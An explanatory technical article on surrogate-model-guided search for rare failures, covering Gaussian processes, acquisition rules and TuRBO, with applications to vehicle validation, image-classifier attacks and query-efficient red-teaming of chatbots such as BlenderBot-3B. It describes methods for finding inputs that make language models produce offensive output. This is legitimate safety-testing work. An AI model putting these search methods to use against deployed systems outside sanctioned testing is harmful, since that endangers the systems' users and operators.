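# Surrogate-model-guided search for adversarial inputs to AI systems

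## The problem: finding rare failures with few queries

Surrogate-guided search is a method for testing AI systems when failures are rare and each test is slow or expensive. The tester runs the system on a few inputs, fits a fast statistical model to the results, and uses that model to choose the next input to try. Structural engineers developed the approach for computer simulations too slow to run thousands of times. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving vehicles, image classifiers and chatbots.

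Rare failures matter because people use these systems at such large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times in every billion, but an evaluation of 1,000 queries would have roughly a 0.1% chance of catching it.

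### Terms

The *target*, also called the victim model or the oracle, is the AI system under test. A *query* is one run of the target on one input, and the *query budget* is the maximum number of runs allowed during the search. Testing is *black-box* when the tester can only feed in inputs and observe outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also counts a system as a black box if its internals are available but too complex to reason about, which includes any large neural network.

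A *scorer* assigns the target's output a number that measures how badly the target failed, and the tester picks a *threshold* at which a score counts as a failure. The *failure set* is the set of all inputs whose scores reach the threshold. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) write it in *ATLAS-AL* as {x ∈ X : f(x) ≥ φ}, where X is the space of allowed inputs, f(x) is the score of the target's output on x, and φ is the threshold. An *adversarial input* is a member of this set that someone deliberately searched for.

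To test an image classifier, the tester starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, so the allowed inputs fill a box around the original. One common score is the classifier's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the right one, and an input counts as a failure when this score rises above zero. The box is narrow in each dimension but has many dimensions, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to alter.

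For a chatbot, the inputs are lines that a user might type. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from 2020. A classifier scored the offensiveness of each user line and reply together from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as a failure. This set-up has no equivalent of ε. Changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning, so someone has to decide what makes two sentences close.

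Lee and colleagues call their task *red teaming*. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term from war games, in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams", to cybersecurity, where hired specialists try to break into a system. It adds that the term is less clearly defined in AI. In the work on surrogates, red teaming means searching for inputs that make the target fail.

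A chatbot that samples its words can also answer the same query safely ninety-nine times and badly once. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour, and they found many queries with a probability above zero but below 1%. A tester who runs each query once will record most of these as safe.

### What random testing costs

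If a fraction p of inputs fails and the tester draws inputs at random, the first failure takes 1/p queries on average. Lee and colleagues drew lines at random from a pool of a million machine-written ones, and 0.8% of them made BlenderBot-3B fail. At that rate, the first failure would take 125 queries on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 37% of testers would still have found none after 125 queries, and a tester would need 373 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

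Measuring the failure rate p takes far more queries than finding one failure. With n random queries, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(pn)), so at p = 0.8% it takes about 12,400 queries to reduce that error to 10%.

The failure rate also depends on where the inputs come from. The same chatbot failed on 25.2% of lines from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. At that rate, random sampling finds a failure every four queries on average, so guided search can improve on it much less. Guided selection roughly doubled the failure rate on this pool, to 50.2%, but raised it about thirteenfold on the machine-written pool, to 10.3%.

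*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. The tests varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a missed runway as a failure. Guided search found 571 failures in 999 runs. At the paper's estimated failure rate of 0.58%, random sampling of realistic approaches would have found about six. The true rate is unknown, and this estimate comes from the surrogate itself. Searching over two inputs is also far easier than searching over 3,072 pixel values or a sentence.

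### The search loop

*An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) uses a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. The input x is a random number between 0 and 1. With the sign flipped so that higher is worse, the score is −cos(8x), and a score above zero is a failure. Between 0.215 and 0.6 the test gives no result, which represents a driving test where the car never pulls out, so there is no distance to measure. This leaves two strips of failures, from 0.196 to 0.215 and from 0.982 to 1, which together make up 3.69% of the range. Random testing would need 27 queries on average to find a failure.

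1. *Test a few inputs.* Sadeghi and colleagues begin with 12 random points. Nearly two times in three, those 12 contain no failure.
2. *Fit the surrogate.* They use a Gaussian process, a model that gives every untested input a predicted score and an uncertainty. It can learn something even from a start without failures, because the score rises on the way to the first strip: it is −0.70 at x = 0.10 and −0.36 at x = 0.15.
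3. *Rank the candidates.* The surrogate predicts the score of a large batch of random candidates, which costs no queries. The search puts first the candidate that the surrogate is most likely to have placed on the wrong side of the threshold. For an ordinary Gaussian process this is the same as the rule in *Principle of AK methods*, a page of software documentation: divide the distance between prediction and threshold by the uncertainty, and take the smallest result. A candidate predicted at −0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.5 (ratio 1.2) therefore goes ahead of one predicted at −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1 (ratio 2).
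4. *Query the target* on the winner.
5. *Refit and repeat*, until even the likeliest mistake is improbable or the budget runs out.

On this toy problem, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.036 on average, against a true rate of 0.0369. A simpler version, which filled the undefined stretch with a constant, stopped far too early because the surrogate's uncertainty was low. It reported a failure rate of 0.019, and its F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.66. Finding one strip perfectly and missing the other would give almost exactly these figures, so the search probably missed one strip, which held half of the failures.

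Sadeghi and colleagues also modelled an autonomous car joining a main road at a T-junction, with a true failure rate of 3.82%. Their method stopped after 81 queries on average, and its estimates over five repeats had a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. Eighty-one random tests would produce about three failures, giving an estimate with a relative error of 56%.

The loop depends on a score that measures how close the target came to failing. A surrogate given only pass or fail verdicts eventually learned both of these problems, but it had not met its stopping rule after 150 rounds on either. Corso and colleagues make the same point about vehicles and aircraft. Random search can be intractable when failures are rare, but a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, steers the search toward less safe conditions before it finds a collision.

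### Four goals

How the search should rank its candidates depends on what the tester wants to learn.

A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that the target never does a certain thing. Corso and colleagues call the search for such a counterexample *falsification*. A variant looks for the failure most likely to occur in practice. Most attacks on image classifiers look for any one failure, so they push the score up until the label changes and then stop.

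A developer who wants to repair a chatbot needs many different failures, because hundreds of near-copies of one failure add little information beyond the first. Lee and colleagues therefore count failures and also penalize overlap, which they measure by how many short word sequences the failing inputs share.

Gibson and colleagues want to map the failure set, which requires a model that can classify any input as inside or outside the set, and examples from throughout its interior. An attack that converges on the nearest failure leaves most of the set unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the same drawback in falsification methods for autonomous systems, which tend to find only one failure, either the most likely or the most severe.

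The fourth goal is to estimate the failure rate, which regulators need when they certify an aircraft. Unlike the other three, this goal requires a probability distribution over the inputs the target will receive in use. Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate for the runway detector depends heavily on the distribution they assumed.

They also argue that estimating the rate achieves the other aims, since a good estimate requires knowing where the failures are. That is right in principle, but in their own experiments a fixed budget achieved some goals better than others. They tried three ranking rules, separately and together, on a two-input test problem with two square failure regions, one less likely to come up than the other. Each run had 90 queries, and they averaged the results over five runs.

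| Ranking rule | Queries that hit a failure | Coverage of the input space (0 to 1) | Relative error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where the surrogate is least certain | 4.4% | 0.233 | 4.4% |
| Refine the predicted edge of the failure set | 41.1% | 0.056 | 93.7% |
| Sample where the surrogate predicts failure | 70.7% | 0.066 | 21.7% |
| All three in turn | 29.8% | 0.138 | 3.6% |

Sampling where the surrogate predicts failures is best for a tester who only wants to find many of them, but its estimate of the failure rate was off by a fifth. Sampling where the surrogate was least certain found only about four failures in 90 queries, yet its estimate came within 5% of the true rate. Refining the edge gave the worst estimate because, without exploration, it tends to settle on one failure region. The mixture gave the best estimate and also found the likeliest single failure, but it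 found fewer than half as many failures as sampling where the surrogate predicts them. The problem is tiny and there were only five runs, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 94%.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

Researchers use "surrogate model" for two different things, sometimes within one field. Moss and colleagues use it for the statistical predictor in the loop above, which takes an input and returns a predicted score with an uncertainty. Its only information about the target comes from past queries. Engineers also call this predictor a metamodel.

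In much of the work on image attacks, a surrogate is a second AI model that stands in for the target. The tester has full access to it, develops an attack on it, and hopes the attack also works on the target. This stand-in produces its own labels or sentences, and its makers may have trained it without querying the target. Cheng and colleagues use both a stand-in model and a statistical predictor, and distinguish them in a footnote. Their method starts the Gaussian process from the stand-in's scores and corrects them with queries to the target. From here on, "surrogate" means the statistical predictor, and the stand-in is a *substitute model*.

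### From structural engineering to chatbots

The current form of the loop draws heavily on *AK-MCS* (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011), published in *Structural Safety*. Structural engineers want to know the probability that a design fails when its loads and materials vary. The direct method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws a large population of random cases, runs the computer model on each and counts the failures, but this can take too long if the model is slow. Echard and colleagues kept the large population but ran the slow model on only a small part of it. They used kriging, another name for Gaussian process modelling, to predict the rest and choose which cases to run next.

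Vehicle testers had the same difficulty, but with driving simulators instead of models of structures. By 2020, *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) listed surrogate models among the standard tools for finding failures, alongside reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. The aim had also narrowed. Sadeghi and colleagues note that an earlier study by Beglerovic and colleagues looked for failures of an autonomous vehicle but did not try to find all of them or estimate their rate. That study used Bayesian optimisation, the version of the loop that searches for the highest score.

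Security researchers also adopted Bayesian optimisation. Cheng and colleagues credit Suya and colleagues with the first attack to use it, against spam filters in 2017. From 2019, others used it against deep neural networks, including image classifiers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues applied it to chatbots and image generators, and had to convert each sentence into a list of numbers before a Gaussian process could handle it. Gibson and colleagues, who work on images, ask where the score crosses the threshold, which is close to the question Echard and colleagues started from.

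## Predicting failures and choosing the next query

In each round of the search, a formula called an *acquisition rule* ranks the untested inputs using the surrogate's predicted score and uncertainty for each. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process.

### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The tester specifies that distribution through two functions. The prior mean m(x) is the score to expect at x before any test. The *kernel* k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at x and x′, which sets how strongly one score predicts the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

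k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of the scores around the prior mean. The *length scale* ℓ is roughly how far apart two points must be before their scores can differ much. The correlation between scores is 0.61 for points one length scale apart and 0.01 for points three length scales apart.

After n queries, the distribution of the score at an untested input x is still normal. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive its mean and variance in the chapter *Regression*. With a prior mean included, they are:

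μ(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The vector y holds the n observed scores, and m holds their prior means. K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between tested inputs, kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each tested input, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in a single score. The predicted score is the prior mean at x plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and their prior means. The predicted variance is the prior variance at x minus the reduction from the queries made so far.

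In the simplest case, s = 1, ℓ = 1, the prior mean is zero, there is no noise, and one query at x = 0 has returned a score of +1. The formulas then reduce to μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²). At x = 1, the prediction is 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At x = 3, it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost exactly the prior, so the query gives almost no information about inputs that far away.

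If a second query at x = 2 also returns +1, the prediction at x = 1 rises to 1.07. If it returns −1, the prediction falls to zero. The standard deviation at x = 1 drops to 0.59 either way, because the variance formula uses the tested inputs but not their scores. If the kernel stays fixed, a tester who always queries the most uncertain input could therefore list every query before running the target.

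The prior mean deserves more care than it usually gets. If the prior mean and the failure threshold are both zero, the surrogate gives every input far from the data a 50% chance of failing. To match BlenderBot-3B's failure rate of 0.8% on machine-written lines, with s = 1, the prior mean must be about −2.4. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes a constant prior mean as perhaps the most common choice. The tester can estimate that constant from the scores, along with the kernel's parameters.

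Noise matters for chatbots that sample their words. If the noise in the one-query example has a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction at x = 0 falls from 1 to 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Repeating the query is now worthwhile, because a second +1 at the same place would raise the prediction to 0.89 and cut the standard deviation to 0.33. But the formulas assume that noise is normal and equally large everywhere, and that assumption poorly fits a line that fails only on rare runs.

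### Fitting the length scale and the noise

The length scale determines how strongly each result affects the surrogate's predictions at other inputs. In the noiseless example, a length scale of 0.3 would give a prediction at x = 1 of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 1.00, and a length scale of 3 would give 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.32. For the same observation, the predicted chance of a failure at x = 1 is 50% with a length scale of 0.3, 78% with 1 and 99.8% with 3.

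Testers usually choose the values that make the observed scores most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log marginal likelihood, which with a prior mean of zero is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σₙ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the scores would be surprising under the chosen parameters. The second is low when the parameters allow many different patterns of scores, so it penalises needless flexibility.

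Rasmussen and Williams show how a wrong length scale distorts the fit. They generated data with a length scale of 1 and noise of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and fitted the other parameters. At 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, so the curve bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points, and the error bars widened quickly between them. At 3, the noise rose to 0.89, and the fit treated most of the real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values.

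A dozen scores may not determine the parameters so clearly. Frazier describes how the tester can put a prior on the parameters to rule out implausible values, or average the predictions over many plausible settings instead of relying on one. The problem grows with the number of parameters. Lee and colleagues gave every coordinate of their sentence embedding its own length scale so that coordinates irrelevant to offensiveness could drop out, but each length scale is another parameter to learn from the same queries.

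### The cost of many queries

Fitting a Gaussian process to n past queries takes about n³/6 arithmetic operations, and computing each candidate's variance takes another n²/2. At 1,000 queries, the fit needs about 170 million operations, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. At 20,000, a query budget that Lee and colleagues used, it needs 1.3 trillion, and the loop repeats the fit in every round. With a large pool, computing the variances can take more operations than the fit. Computing them from scratch for a million candidates after 1,000 queries takes 500 billion operations, 3,000 times as many as the fit.

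The time the surrogate takes to choose a query matters only if it is comparable to the time the target takes to run. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, searched the settings of a cosmological simulation with seven inputs. Picking the next setting from 2,000 random candidates took 20 seconds and running the simulation took about three minutes, so choosing added roughly a tenth to the time per run. For a chatbot that answers in two seconds, choosing the query would take ten times as long as getting the answer.

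One remedy is to fit the surrogate to fewer points. Lee and colleagues used a subset of past queries chosen by farthest point clustering, which selects points that lie far from one another. They also queried in batches, so that one fit served many queries. A spread-out subset preserves the broad shape of the score but discards the close neighbours that would locate the edge of a failure region precisely. Bryan and colleagues instead used only the nearest tested inputs for each prediction, reasoning that distant ones hardly affect the result.

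Changing the kernel can also reduce the computation. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for testing generative models, describes a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = e(x)ᵀe(x′), where e(x) is a list of d numbers that represents the input. The main computation then involves a d-by-d table, regardless of the number of queries. Building the table from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, and updating it after a new query takes on the order of d². This saves time once there are more than d queries.

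In exchange for this saving, the surrogate can represent fewer kinds of functions. Under a linear kernel, the score must change at a constant rate along each coordinate, so the surrogate cannot represent a small pocket of failures surrounded by safe inputs. Once the queries have covered all d directions well, its uncertainty also becomes small everywhere, including in regions that nobody has tested. With a squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty returns to its value before any queries within a few length scales of the data.

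### Pass/fail verdicts and other surrogates

The formulas above are exact only for scores with normally distributed noise, but many graders return only pass or fail. The standard model for pass/fail results is a Gaussian process classifier, which models a hidden score and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability of failure. This model has no exact solution, so the software has to approximate one.

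Huang and colleagues mostly skipped this step. They coded failures as 1 and successes as 0 and applied the ordinary formulas as if the noise were normal. Predictions can then fall outside 0 to 1, like the 1.07 in the two-query example. They also tried a classifier when estimating the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, from 1% of a benchmark. Its estimate was off by 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and by 5.2 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. The ordinary formulas with tuned text embeddings were off by 2.2 and 1.7 points. Huang and colleagues think classifiers need more work before a firm conclusion, and two benchmarks are little evidence, but treating failures as ordinary numbers evidently can work for estimating an average error rate.

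Any model that supplies a prediction and a measure of uncertainty can replace the Gaussian process. A random forest fits many decision trees to resampled versions of the data, averages their predictions, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. A neural ensemble does the same with several networks trained from different random starts. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce et al., 2019) lists random forests, Bayesian neural networks, and Bayesian linear regression on a network's internal features among the attempts to handle more inputs and more queries than a standard Gaussian process can.

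These models avoid the cubic growth in computation, but their disagreement is a less reliable measure of uncertainty. Each tree extends its outermost predictions unchanged beyond the training data, so trees trained on the same scores can agree closely about a region where none of them has data. The models also need enough data to be useful. Huang and colleagues compared random sampling with four older methods that choose queries using a random forest or a logistic regression, again sampling 1% of each benchmark. Across nine benchmarks, the model-guided methods had the smaller average error in only 13 of 36 comparisons. Those methods differ from ProEval in more than the surrogate, so the result does not rank surrogate types, but it shows that fitting a model to a handful of verdicts can easily give worse estimates than random sampling.

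### Six acquisition rules on three candidates

Suppose the failure threshold φ is 0, the best score so far is 0.5, and three candidates remain. The surrogate predicts a score of 0.6 for A (standard deviation 0.2), 0.0 for B (standard deviation 0.5), and −0.3 for C (standard deviation 1.0). A looks like a near-certain failure, B is about as likely to be a failure as not, and C is probably safe but largely unexplored.

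In the formulas below, cdf(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and pdf(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. f* is the best score so far, and Δ = μ − f*.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | cdf((μ − φ)/σ) | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.382 | A |
| Expected improvement | Δ cdf(Δ/σ) + σ pdf(Δ/σ) | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.120 | A |
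| Upper confidence bound, κ = 1 | μ + κσ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | μ + κσ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 | C |
| Thompson sampling | highest point of a random draw | 71% | 11% | 18% | usually A |
| Straddle | 1.96σ − \|μ − φ\| | −0.21 | 0.98 | 1.66 | C |
| Restricted variance | σ² if μ ≥ φ, otherwise excluded | 0.04 | 0.25 | excluded | B |

Choosing the input with the highest *probability of failure* suits a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible, a task that *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) calls active search. This rule is optimal when one query is left, but may not be when there are more. Suppose ten unrelated inputs each have a 50% chance of failing, while ten near-identical inputs have a 40% chance of all failing together and otherwise all pass. A tester with ten queries who follows the rule will test the unrelated inputs and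 find five failures on average. Testing one near-identical input first, then continuing with the others if it fails or switching to the unrelated inputs if it passes, finds 6.7 on average. The paper proves that a short-sighted rule can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks slightly further ahead. Testers approximate because the time needed to plan perfectly grows exponentially with the number of queries left. The rule also ignores overlap between failures, so some methods add a penalty for it.

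*Expected improvement* answers a different question: if this were the last query, by how much would it raise the best score on average? An input that falls short of f* counts as zero improvement, not as a loss, so uncertainty helps a candidate. C nearly ties with A for this reason, though its predicted score is far lower. Frazier credits the rule to Močkus in 1975 and calls it the most commonly used. (The closed form printed in his tutorial has a slip for candidates predicted to beat f*. It gives A a value of 0.101 and would wrongly put C first.)

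Expected improvement suits a search for the single worst failure or for a first failure. It is less suited to finding as many failures as possible. If the best score so far were 0.8 instead of 0.5, A's expected improvement would drop to 0.017 and C's to 0.069. The rule would then pass over A, which has a 99.9% chance of causing a failure, because A would probably not beat the best score. Lee and colleagues avoid this by capping the reference score at the failure threshold, which is zero here. Leaving aside their diversity penalty, A then scores 0.60, C 0.27 and B 0.20.

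Noise also makes the reference score unreliable, because the highest score observed may be due largely to luck. For this case, Frazier describes an alternative called the *knowledge gradient*, which values a query by how much its result should raise the highest predicted score across all inputs, including those the tester has not run. This takes more computation because the program has to simulate possible results and refit the surrogate to each.

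The *upper confidence bound* adds a fixed number of standard deviations, κ, to the prediction. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note that querying wherever the uncertainty is largest wastes runs on places that cannot hold the maximum, while querying wherever the prediction is highest tends to get stuck on a minor peak. They prove that when the search uses the sum of both terms, the average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks to zero as the search goes on. In the example, the pick moves from A to C once κ exceeds 1.125.

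Their proof sets κ² in round t to 2 log(Nt²π²/6δ), where N is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a pool of a million lines and δ = 0.1, κ is 5.8 in the first round and grows in later rounds. With κ at 5.8, C would score 5.5 and A only 1.8. A tester with a few hundred queries would spend most of them exploring, so the guarantee is little help in choosing κ for so few queries.

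*Thompson sampling* replaces the formula with a random draw. The program draws one complete set of scores from the surrogate's distribution and queries the input with the highest score. The percentages in the table assume that the three scores are independent. Repeating the draw gives a batch of different queries to run in parallel, and Eriksson and colleagues chose the method largely because the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the batch. Like the upper confidence bound, it looks for the highest score, so its exploration is poorly suited to mapping a region or counting failures.

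*Straddle* is used to find the edge of the failure set. Bryan and colleagues designed it to favour inputs near the threshold and far from earlier queries. A negative value, such as A's −0.21, means that the 95% interval around the prediction does not reach the threshold, so the surrogate's prediction in effect already settles which side the input is on.

They compared it with simpler rules on three artificial functions, counting the queries each rule needed before the surrogate put 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold (95% for the function with four inputs).

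| Rule | Wavy function, 2 inputs | Function with jumps, 2 inputs | Wavy function, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Likeliest mistake | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Largest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Chance of a mistake × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Querying the point most likely to be a mistake did worst because, once it found a point on the edge, it kept returning to the same spot. This ranking doesn't always get stuck, since it worked for Sadeghi and colleagues on their one-input problem, but it has nothing to prevent this. Multiplying the probability of a mistake by the standard deviation fixes the problem and is about as good as straddle. It was better on the function with jumps, and on the other two the difference was within the spread between runs.

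Straddle is still in use. *Physics-informed Bayesian optimization of high-order harmonic generation in gases* (2026), a study of converting laser light to shorter wavelengths, used a version of expected improvement to find the most efficient settings and straddle to map the region of settings above a chosen efficiency.

*Restricted variance* comes from Huang and colleagues, who want failures that differ from one another. Among the inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail, the rule picks the one with the highest variance. The full condition for admitting an input is μ + βσ ≥ φ, and the table uses β = 0, which admits anything with at least a 50% chance of failing. Small changes in β change the choice here. Any β strictly between −3 and 0 excludes B and C, so the rule picks A, while a β of 0.3 or above admits C, which has the highest variance. Because the cut-off is sharp, a small change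 in a prediction can also change the choice. If B's prediction were −0.01 instead of 0, the rule at β = 0 would exclude B and pick A.

### When the surrogate's uncertainty is wrong

All these rules assume that μ and σ are reliable. If a surrogate is well calibrated, about 95% of true scores lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their predictions. A tester can check this during the search by comparing each new score with the surrogate's prediction from just before the query.

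Suppose first that all the standard deviations are wrong by the same factor. The order by probability of failure does not change, since every candidate's distance from the threshold is divided by the same wrong number, although the probabilities themselves are off. Restricted variance with β = 0 also picks the same candidate. The other rules add or weigh uncertainty against the predicted score, so their balance shifts:

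- With every standard deviation doubled, expected improvement switches from A to C, by 0.46 to 0.21. With every one halved, A's lead over C grows from a sixth to ninefold.
- Doubling the standard deviations has the same effect on the upper confidence bound as doubling κ, so at κ = 1 the pick moves from A to C.
- Thompson sampling picks A about 95% of the time when the standard deviations are half what they should be, and hardly explores.
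- Straddle holds out longer. It still picks C at half the correct values, but moves to B at a quarter.

Uneven errors do more damage. Suppose the length scale is too long for the region around C, so that the surrogate predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 there when 1.0 would be right. C's predicted chance of failing drops from 38% to 0.1%, and none of the rules in the table would select it, except Thompson sampling on a very unlikely draw. The mistake then persists, because only a query near C could reveal it. Overestimating the danger does less harm, because the search queries the input, gets a low score and corrects the prediction. A miscalibrated search therefore tends to miss failures more than it predicts false ones, and a long run of safe results is weak evidence that no failures remain. The simpler surrogate of Sadeghi and colleagues erred in this direction when it stopped early.

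If the length scale is too short, by contrast, the surrogate learns almost nothing about other inputs from each query, and uncertainty is high nearly everywhere. Straddle and the upper confidence bound then spread queries evenly, while probability of failure, if the prior mean is low, selects near-copies of failures already found. Bryan and colleagues add that uncertainty is highest at the edges of the input space, where a point has neighbours on only one side, so rules that depend on uncertainty tend to over-sample the edges.

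Having many input dimensions produces the same effect even with a sensible kernel. For two random points in a box with sides of length 1, and a length scale of 1, the correlation between their scores at the typical distance is about 0.85 in 2 dimensions, 0.19 in 20 and 0.0002 in 100. A longer length scale restores the correlation, but only by assuming that the score changes slowly over the whole box. Frazier puts the practical limit for Bayesian optimisation at about 20 dimensions in most successful applications, far below the 3,072 pixel values of even a small image. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the space grows so much faster than the query budget that large uncertain regions always remain, and the common rules for choosing queries usually keep exploring them instead of following up the promising inputs already found.

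## Search regions that move, grow and shrink

A *trust region* is a box around the best input found so far. The search takes its next queries only from inside the box, moves the box when it finds a higher score, and resizes it according to how well the search is going. Engineers had long used trust regions with simple linear or quadratic models. In 2019, Eriksson and colleagues combined them with Gaussian processes in an algorithm called TuRBO, now a standard baseline for searches over many variables.

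### Distance and volume in many dimensions

A square holding 1% of the unit square has sides of 0.1. A cube holding 1% of the unit cube has sides of 0.63 in 10 dimensions and 0.955 in 100 dimensions. The 100-dimensional cube still spans almost the full range of every input, so limiting the search to 1% of the space changes very little.

A better test of whether a box is local is how well the score at one point in it predicts the score at another. The table uses 100 dimensions and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. The last column gives the correlation between the scores at two points separated by the typical distance between random points in the box.

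| Side of the box | Share of the unit cube's volume | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| 0.955 | 1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.72 |

A box with sides of 0.8 excludes nearly all of the space, yet the points inside it are still almost uncorrelated under this kernel. The surrogate can start to use the value at one point to predict the value at another only when the sides shrink to about 0.4.

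Nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume also lies close to its boundary. In 100 dimensions, 99.997% of the unit cube is within 0.05 of at least one face, so random candidates almost always have some inputs near their extremes.

### Why one surrogate can struggle

With data this sparse, a surrogate for the whole space may learn almost nothing. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured how much information each new query is expected to give a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5. With 24 input dimensions, 5,000 evenly spread queries were still practically independent of one another.

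The score can also be flat across most of the space and change sharply in a small part of it, but a standard Gaussian process uses the same length scales, variance and noise everywhere. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot-control problem with 14 inputs. They placed 20 boxes with sides of 0.4 at random, sampled 200 points in each, and trained one Gaussian process on all 4,000 points and a separate one on the points in each box.

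The local models predicted held-out scores better than the global model in all 50 trials, although each had a twentieth of the data. Their average log loss was 1.174, against 1.284 for the global model, so they gave the true scores about 12% more probability density. The best-fitting variance and noise differed widely between boxes. The global model needed a high noise setting everywhere to account for the noisiest regions.

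Eriksson and colleagues also blame the usual acquisition rules for exploring too much, which Hvarfner and colleagues dispute.

### TuRBO step by step

TuRBO first scales every input to the range 0 to 1. Eriksson and colleagues minimize a function, so the steps below flip the sign to make higher scores worse.

1. *Start.* Query a set of spread-out inputs and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. *Centre the box* on the input with the highest score. If scores are noisy, use the tested input with the highest predicted score, so that one lucky result does not fix the centre.
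3. *Set the sides.* The base side length L starts at 0.8. The side for input i is Lᵢ = λᵢL / (λ₁λ₂…λ_d)^(1/d), where λᵢ is that input's length scale and d is the number of inputs. With two inputs, length scales of 0.2 and 0.8, and L = 0.4, the sides are 0.2 and 0.8. The box is long where the score changes slowly and short where it changes quickly, but its volume stays at L^d.
4. *Choose a batch of queries* by Thompson sampling from up to 5,000 candidates inside the box.
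5. *Count successes and failures.* A batch succeeds if at least one query beats the best score so far. A success resets the count of failures, and a failure resets the count of successes.
6. *Resize the box.* Three successes in a row double L, up to a maximum of 1.6. A run of d/q failed batches, rounded up, halves it, where q is the number of queries in a batch.
7. *Restart* with new points when L falls below 0.5⁷, or about 0.0078.

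If the search never improves, L starts at 0.8 and falls below the limit on the seventh halving, when it reaches 0.00625. Each halving takes about d failed queries, so a search over 100 input values uses about 700 queries before abandoning a region. A search over the 3,072 values in a small colour image would use about 21,500.

The box therefore stays large for much of a high-dimensional search. Step 4 keeps the queries local in the meantime because, when there are more than 20 inputs, each candidate changes about 20 of them and leaves the rest at the centre's values. With 100 inputs, a length scale of 1 and sides of 0.8, a candidate that changes every input has a typical correlation of 0.07 with the centre. Changing only 20 raises this to 0.59.

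TuRBO can also run several boxes at once, each with its own surrogate. For each query in a batch, it draws one random function from every surrogate and picks the point where any of these functions is highest within its box. Boxes with promising scores therefore get more queries. When fitting a model of the universe to observations, a problem with 12 inputs, a single box sometimes settled on a poor peak, and five boxes did better. But every box needs its own starting points, so with 20 boxes on a rover-navigation problem, TuRBO used 2,000 queries before the guided search began.

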